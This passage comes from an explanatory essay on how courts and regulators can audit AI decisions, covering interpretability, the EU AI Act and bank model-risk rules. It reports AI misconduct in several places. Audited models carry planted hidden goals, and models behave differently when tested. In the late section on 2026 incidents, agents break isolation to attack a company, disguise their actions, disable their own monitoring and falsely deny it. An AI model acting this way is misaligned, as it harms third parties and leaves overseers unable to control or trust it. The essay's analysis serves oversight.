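The best practical results come from audits of models in which researchers had planted a fault. In the model with the hidden goal, one internal feature related to the scoring programs' biases was active in all 100 short conversations that Lindsey and colleagues tried. When they kept the words but removed the conversation format, the feature was active in only one. The model also tended to end an answer about law schools by advising the user to call the emergency services or to vote. Suppressing the features related to those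 biases reduced the emergency advice from 42% of answers to 6%, and the voting advice from 56% to 0%.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses ordinary sentences instead of a list of features. One language model describes a set of activations in words, and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description. AI agents with this tool investigated a deliberately misaligned model more successfully than agents without it. The tool also helped Anthropic's auditors find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction and doesn't directly reward them for being true, even though they read like explanations that someone could quote in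 a letter. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons can also help an auditor find hidden behaviours. They compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original version. Such a comparison could help an employer whose supplier updates its model, if someone with access to both versions carried it out. The neurons were less useful for detecting harmful text, where they generally outperformed a keyword search but usually did worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

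Planting a fault in a model is a fair way to test whether a method can find one, but it doesn't show how many faults remain in a model where nobody knows what to look for.

### What the research teams now aim for

The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the two best known in industry, have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had historically aimed to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully, but that its priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. It now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved and detecting problems that its written reasoning doesn't mention. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a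 post by eight members of that team, Smith describes a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems on which the team can measure its progress.

These are decisions about priorities, and neither team has shown that a full account is impossible. Part of Anthropic's reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes the need more urgent. The tools are still improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version of a technique for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its computation, which finds intermediate steps more reliably than earlier versions. They ask readers to treat the result like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. But a legislator drafting a duty to explain models shouldn't assume that a complete account of a large language model will soon be available, because the people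 best placed to produce one are mostly working on something else.

### Making the findings auditable

If a provider told a court that an internal feature caused a rejection, and the claimant's expert disagreed, the court would have no agreed standard for deciding between them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a real disagreement of this kind. Two peer-reviewed studies explained the same behaviour of a neural network by different mechanisms, and both looked credible. A third study later found that each was partly right, but that their experiments had differed too much to allow a direct comparison of the results.

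Small choices can have this effect. In a common test called activation patching, researchers take an input that produces a certain behaviour and an altered one that doesn't. They copy the activity of one component k from the first run into the second and measure how much of the behaviour returns:

Δ(k) = F(altered input, with k restored) − F(altered input)

In a hiring model, F might be the score for "Invite" minus the score for "Reject". If F is −2 for the altered CV and rises to 1 when the researchers restore a component, then Δ is 3 and the component looks important. But the ranking of components can change depending on how the researchers altered the CV and whether they measure probabilities or raw scores. An expert could try several versions and report the most convenient one, much as a lender can choose among SHAP reference groups.

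Lan and colleagues propose a system with three parts. A public platform would collect replications, failed attempts and criticisms, which now get lost in chat servers and forum threads. It would also let authors revise their claims at any time. Experts would turn the practices that prove useful into guidelines. A tracking system would record the experiments, assumptions and earlier claims that each claim depends on.

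The tracking would be especially useful in legal disputes. Suppose a provider claims that Mr Novak's surname didn't affect his rejection. The claim relies on a test in which the provider suppressed one feature, on a label identifying it as the feature for Czech surnames, and on a check that it responds to such names. If someone later shows that the feature misses half of those names, the system would flag the claim about Mr Novak and every other claim that relied on the feature.

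The paper's initial checks address several of the problems described above:

| Problem | Check |
|---|---|
| The explanation fails on other data | Try altered inputs and data that played no part in finding it |
| The researchers chose favourable examples | Test random or complete samples and report the failures |
| The method might find the same thing in a meaningless network | Run it on random models or scrambled labels |
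| The evidence is only a correlation | Disable or replace the component and measure the effect |
| The feature misses cases of its concept | Measure how many it catches |

Lan and colleagues compare their plan to standards in other fields, such as the GRADE system for judging the certainty of medical evidence. They want the guidelines tried in practice before anyone relies on them, and warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. The plan also depends on outsiders being able to repeat an experiment. They can do that with open models, but if a commercial provider keeps its model's weights secret, they need the provider to give them access.

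### What a court or regulator could accept now

A court could accept an internal finding as supporting evidence about one decision if the provider tested it on the person's exact file, using the version of the model that made the decision. The provider would also need to report every intervention it tried, including those that changed nothing, and show that suppressing unrelated features had less effect. A court should treat an attribution graph without such a test as only a hypothesis.

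In most cases the court should first ask for a simpler test, which is to change the file and rerun the model. An internal test helps when the suspected influence is difficult to remove from the file. For example, a model might infer an applicant's age from dates, job titles and software skills scattered over two pages. Removing all of those clues would produce a different CV, but researchers might be able to suppress a feature for age inside the model without changing the text.

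The GDPR requires a concise and intelligible explanation, so the applicant should receive a sentence such as "the model treated you as close to retirement age, and this lowered your score" rather than the graph, which can contain hundreds of nodes even after pruning. The test results should be available to a court or an authority.

A regulator should give positive findings more weight than negative ones. If a provider's own tests show that an ethnicity feature changed even a few decisions, the regulator has a strong reason to act, however incomplete the rest of the analysis is. A report that a search of 30 million features found none for ethnicity deserves much less weight, because the concept may be split among many narrow features, carry a different label or lie in the part of the model's computation that the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

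A claim to have removed the concept needs the same caution. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. A provider that trains its model to ignore ethnicity could likewise hide the concept without realising that the model still has it.

Narrower statements can still be useful. A provider might report that suppressing a particular feature changed the decision on 4 of 2,000 representative applications. A regulator could accept that as evidence about this feature and this kind of application. To find out whether ethnicity affects decisions by any route, the regulator has to test the model's behaviour by comparing large numbers of decisions.

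Many companies that use AI couldn't supply any of this evidence themselves. An employer that rents a language model over the internet usually sees only the text that goes in and comes out. If Mr Novak's case depended on a test of the model's internals, the provider would have to run it.

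## What can a regulator reasonably demand?

Mr Novak can ask the warehouse company about his own application, and he has to rely on the letter it sends him. A public authority that doubts the same screening tool can go to the firm that built it, demand documents, run its own tests, compare all 350 rejections and study trade secrets that the authority must keep confidential. It also doesn't need a short answer in plain language if it employs people who can read code and statistics.

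But a regulator also has a harder question to answer, which is whether the tool works acceptably for everyone, including people who never complain.

### What the provider has to write down

From December 2027, Article 11 of the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, to prepare technical documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date. *EU AI Act* requires the documentation to give authorities, "in a clear and comprehensive form", the information they need to check compliance.

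The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents, starting with the system's purpose, its version and how it interacts with other software. The next part, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, covers the algorithms' general logic, what the system is designed to optimise for, and the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them. The provider must also include signed and dated test reports.

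Selbst and Barocas argued that the information needed to justify a rule often lies outside the model, and a regulator can look for it in this file. If the screening tool ranks applicants by how closely they resemble people the company promoted in the past, the file should disclose this. The regulator could then ask whether those promotions were fair to women before examining any individual rejection.

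Annex IV doesn't require a provider to describe how the trained model behaves. The provider of a tool built on a language model might describe its "general logic" in a few pages that would fit any competitor's product. The provider also writes the documentation itself, so an authority needs other evidence to check it.

Some of that evidence should come from logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. However, the article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. A hiring tool's log might therefore omit the exact text the model received, although that text revealed the missing page in Mr Novak's case. The log may also no longer exist if he complains after eight months. An authority should tell the company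 to preserve its records as soon as a complaint arrives.

### Data first, source code last

According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, providers must give market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system, where the authorities need it for their work. An authority can get source code only if it makes a reasoned request, needs the code to assess whether the system complies, and has either exhausted the tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient.

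This order is sensible because an authority can often learn more from data than from code. If the training data contain hardly any women in management, it can see the problem without reading any code. The source code of a simple scorecard may contain the whole rule, but a neural network's code mostly describes how the layers connect, and what the model has learned is stored in a separate file of weights. Article 74 mentions source code but not weights. An authority that wants to examine a model's internals may therefore have to argue that the weights count as source code, or rely on its general powers under the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation.

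That regulation also lets authorities obtain products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, and Article 74 lets them do this remotely. An inspector could open an account as an ordinary employer and submit test CVs, so the provider could not prepare a special version for the inspection.

For banks, the market surveillance authority is normally the financial supervisor, which already examines their models for other reasons. Article 78 requires authorities to protect any confidential information they obtain, so a company that cites trade secrecy to withhold material from an affected person has a much weaker case for withholding it from a regulator.

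Under Article 73, providers must also report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify. The provider must investigate, and must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, which helps preserve the version needed for a rerun.

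### The language model underneath

If the screening tool uses another company's language model, its provider may know little about that model. Since August 2025, the AI Act has placed separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The required documentation, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, includes the architecture, the number of parameters (mainly the weights), the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices. The developer must supply it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

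A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter includes a standard documentation form. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), says the code partly addresses the problem that banks can't see how the models they buy work or how developers trained them.

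An authority investigating a screening tool can ask the AI Office for help if it can't get information about the underlying model. Article 75 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. If the rejections began after an update, a description of what changed between the two versions might help explain why the tool rejected Mr Novak, but the number of parameters won't.

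### How bank supervisors treat models they can't read

Bank supervisors have dealt with complicated models for longer than most regulators. They use the term "model risk" for the danger that a bank will lose money because a model is wrong or misused.

The Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under this guidance, explanation is one kind of evidence among several. It recommends that independent experts with enough influence to force changes challenge each important model. The bank should also examine the model's design, compare its predictions with what later happened, and keep monitoring it. Where checking the theory behind a model isn't practical, the bank may use measures of interpretability or compare the model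 with others.

Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of law. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as new and changing quickly, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. It therefore doesn't cover a language model that summarises loan applications, though it does cover a much better understood credit-scoring model. It defines model risk by its financial consequences, so a wrongful refusal hardly counts unless it costs the bank money. American applicants have to rely on Regulation B to get reasons for a refusal.

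Models bought from other companies pose a particular difficulty. The Federal Reserve accepts that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but still expects banks to understand a model's design and performance. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which half of the responding British financial firms only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied the models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter and requires banks to treat any third-party model they don't fully understand as unfit for purpose.

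The BIS paper points out that existing guidance places the toughest demands for an explanation on models that nobody can explain, because it is strictest about the riskiest models and a lack of explainability makes a model riskier. As a middle way, the paper suggests that supervisors first ask developers to justify choosing a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones under widely differing conditions.

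If the complex model is "unambiguously and significantly better", a supervisor could let the bank use it without a full explanation. The paper says the explanation should fall only slightly short of the standard, and the supervisor should consider how risky the use is. The bank would need other safeguards, such as frequent checks that results stay stable, closer human oversight, and automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme situations. The bank should also be ready to stop using the model quickly where mistakes could seriously harm customers or the bank.

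For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, the paper suggests limiting how much the bank can lower that requirement by using them. Under the international Basel III rules, a bank that uses its own models can't report total risk below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If the standard figure is €100 billion, the bank must report at least €72.5 billion. A supervisor might raise that floor to, say, 85% for a model that is hard to explain, which would raise the minimum to €85 billion.

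This works because a bank's safety depends on its loans as a whole, and errors on individual loans can partly cancel out. But wrongly approving someone else's loan doesn't make up for wrongly refusing Ms Weber's. A supervisor's waiver also couldn't release her bank from its duties to her, since the Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that complexity is no excuse. The BIS proposal is a reasonable way to protect banks from their own models, but other safeguards can't give customers the reasons they are legally entitled to.

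### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Several of the safeguards in the BIS paper depend on testing, so it matters how much a successful test proves. Suppose an authority runs 3,000 applications through the screening tool and finds no failures, where a failure means rejecting an applicant who meets every requirement.

If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of 3,000 clean results is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. For a rate of 0.1%, that is

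0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A tool with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass all the tests only about 5% of the time, and a worse tool would pass even less often. The authority can therefore say with 95% confidence that the tool's failure rate is below about 0.1%. If a tool passes n tests without a failure and n is large, this upper limit is roughly 3/n.

Whether a 0.1% failure rate is good enough depends on how many decisions the system makes. With 400 qualified applicants, it would mean fewer than one wrongful rejection on average. The payment-fraud system described earlier handles 4.2 million transactions a day, so the same limit would allow up to 4,200 failures a day. To show that a particular kind of failure happens less than once a day, the bank would need about 12.6 million tests without that failure, equal to three days of transactions.

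The calculation also assumes that the provider doesn't choose which results to report. A tool with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If the provider runs 20 sets of 3,000 tests, each with new applications, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one clean set to show the regulator. An authority should therefore set the number of tests in advance and see every result. To allow for one failure and still reach the 0.1% limit, the authority needs about 4,740 tests instead of 3,000.

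Most importantly, the result covers only inputs like those tested. Suppose all 3,000 CVs were ordinary text files, but 5% of real applicants send scanned pages that the tool can't read. The tool could reject all of those applicants and still have a perfect test record. The limit on the failure rate is also much looser for a small group than for applicants overall. If only 60 of the test applicants were over 60 years old, a clean result shows only that the failure rate for that age group is below about 5%. Thousands of near-copies of the same CV would prove even less, because they aren't independent tests.

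To test for discrimination, the authority can submit matched pairs of CVs, as in the studies described earlier. Suppose the name loses an applicant the interview in 4% of pairs and gains them one in 1%, a net disadvantage of three percentage points. The authority would need about 430 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A public authority could easily run a test of that size, but Mr Novak could not.

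### Asking questions or opening the model

A regulator that can only submit inputs and read the decisions has query-only access. It can measure failure rates and test whether changing an applicant's name changes the decision, but it can miss influences too small to do so. If a foreign name lowers an applicant's score from 90 to 87 and the threshold is 70, the decision stays the same. A regulator that can see the scores will notice the effect with far fewer tests.

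| Access | What an authority can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and training data | The purpose, the design choices and gaps in the data | Whether the system behaves as described |
| Inputs and decisions only | Failure rates and the effect of changing a fact | Influences that nobody thought to test |
| Also scores, written reasoning and saved versions | Small effects, and whether a past result recurs | Influences that the reasoning omits |
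| Weights and internal activity | Whether a suspected internal feature affects decisions, and what changed between versions | Whether anything else produces the same behaviour |

Query-only access is also weak because the company controls which system answers the queries. Slack and colleagues showed how a model could switch to a harmless rule when its inputs looked artificial. To guard against this, an authority can rerun several hundred real applications from the company's logs and compare the results with the original decisions. Large differences would suggest that the authority is testing a different version from the one that made those decisions, although a language model's outputs will vary somewhat anyway.

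Inspecting a model's internals is worthwhile when outside tests leave a specific suspicion. If a provider reports that it has trained its tool to ignore age, a regulator might want to know whether the concept of age is still active inside the model and affects decisions in unusual cases. The regulator could inspect the model on the provider's computers, which would reduce the risk of someone stealing the weights. Inspection can add to behavioural testing but can't replace it, because the internal features found may still be incomplete or mislabelled.

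### Explaining a failure afterwards

In 2026, several AI companies had to explain why their own agents had misbehaved. The companies had every kind of access listed above, so their experience is a good guide to what even a well-equipped regulator could expect.

In July, OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation during a security test communicated with one another and attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then invited outside researchers to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three people established during six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They could reconstruct the order of events and the agents' likely motive, which seems to have been more to find out how the test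 was scored than to steal the answers.

The investigators couldn't read all this themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Some activity was missing from the data. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. A regulator should therefore ask for logs that the system cannot alter.

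OpenAI also set the terms. It excluded its own investigation and planned remedies from the scope, could remove any non-public information from the published report, and allowed at most thirty word-for-word excerpts from the chains of thought. METR reports that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. But METR, unlike an authority with legal powers, depended on an invitation, and it admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgements during drafting and editing.

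A developer's first explanation of a model's behavior can be wrong. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, apparently because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. Its evidence was statements to that effect in the models' chains of thought. In September, Anthropic concluded that it should not have relied on those statements alone, and published a different account.

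Its researchers had rerun the models from chosen points in the transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real hardly changed the behaviour of one model, Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognise it as real. The researchers concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue its task. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often.

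A regulator could ask for causal explanations like these, which came mostly from rerunning the models with altered inputs. Analysis of the models' internals gave only weak support for similar conclusions. To repeat the reruns, an authority would need the full transcripts and the exact model versions, so preserving them is again more urgent than getting access to the weights.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause in the training. Its tests before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious, because they had never combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. When the researchers later simulated such a situation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. No number of tests in other situations would have revealed this failure. One of Anthropic's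 newer monitoring programs would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

In October, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened its safety monitoring after treating routine instructions as permission. One of them then falsely denied having done so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company does not yet have a "satisfying explanation". That admission is more useful to a regulator than a confident explanation that later proves wrong. The regulator can then ask for protection that doesn't depend on knowing the cause, such as monitoring that agents have no permission to change.

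The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. Investigators should look for the motives behind the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. A regulator can reasonably require the investigation, the records and the reruns, but not that the company find the cause in the training, because an honest search may fail.

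### Cost, secrecy and impossibility

Companies object to the cost of meeting demands like these, which is sometimes high. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate a single, exceptionally complicated incident. Testing a hiring tool is much cheaper. At a hypothetical five cents a run, 3,000 tests would cost $150, though someone must still collect realistic CVs and decide which results are wrong. The AI Act already lets smaller companies simplify their documentation, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the 2026 amendments also simplify it for somewhat larger ones. Cost is a good reason to demand more from systems that can do more harm, as bank supervisors do, but a company that automates thousands of rejections can afford to test a sample of them.

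Companies also worry that inspections will expose their secrets. Stolen weights could ruin a company or help criminals, so a company may fairly insist that the inspection take place at its own premises or over a secure connection. These precautions don't justify letting the company decide what the authority may conclude or publish, except where needed to protect real secrets.

The technical objection is partly right. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to meet a strict duty to explain how a deep neural network arrived at each result. In a comment on their paper, CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, warns that strict rules would in effect prohibit the most advanced models and deprive banks of potentially better tools for managing risk. Nobody can currently give a regulator a complete account of how a large language model behaves, so a law that required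 one for every use would effectively ban these models.

A ban on unexplainable models is justified for some decisions. If the law entitles a person to the actual reasons for a refusal, a bank shouldn't refuse people using a model whose reasons it can't find. Such a ban does little harm where a readable model performs almost as well. The readable and unreadable models compared earlier differed by less than two percentage points, which hardly looks like the clear superiority that the BIS paper requires for a waiver.

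The bank could still use the complex model. International guidance for insurance supervisors, summarised in the BIS paper, suggests that insurers could use complex systems only to challenge and refine traditional models. Similarly, a bank could make its decisions with a readable scorecard and use the complex model to flag refusals that look mistaken, which a loan officer would then review. The bank could explain every refusal, and some applicants wrongly refused under the scorecard would get their loans.

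The case for banning the payment-fraud system is much weaker. It has to decide almost instantly, it prevents losses, and an analyst can release a wrongly blocked payment. A regulator could accept test results, close monitoring and a quick way to reach that analyst, even if nobody can explain every block in full. The same evidence and safeguards would be harder to accept for a prison sentence or the withdrawal of a disabled person's benefits, where the harm begins at once and a later correction can't fully undo it.

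A provider that claims an explanation is impossible should at least have to show the regulator how the best readable model performed on the same task. Without that comparison, the regulator can't tell whether the task requires an unreadable model or the provider preferred one.
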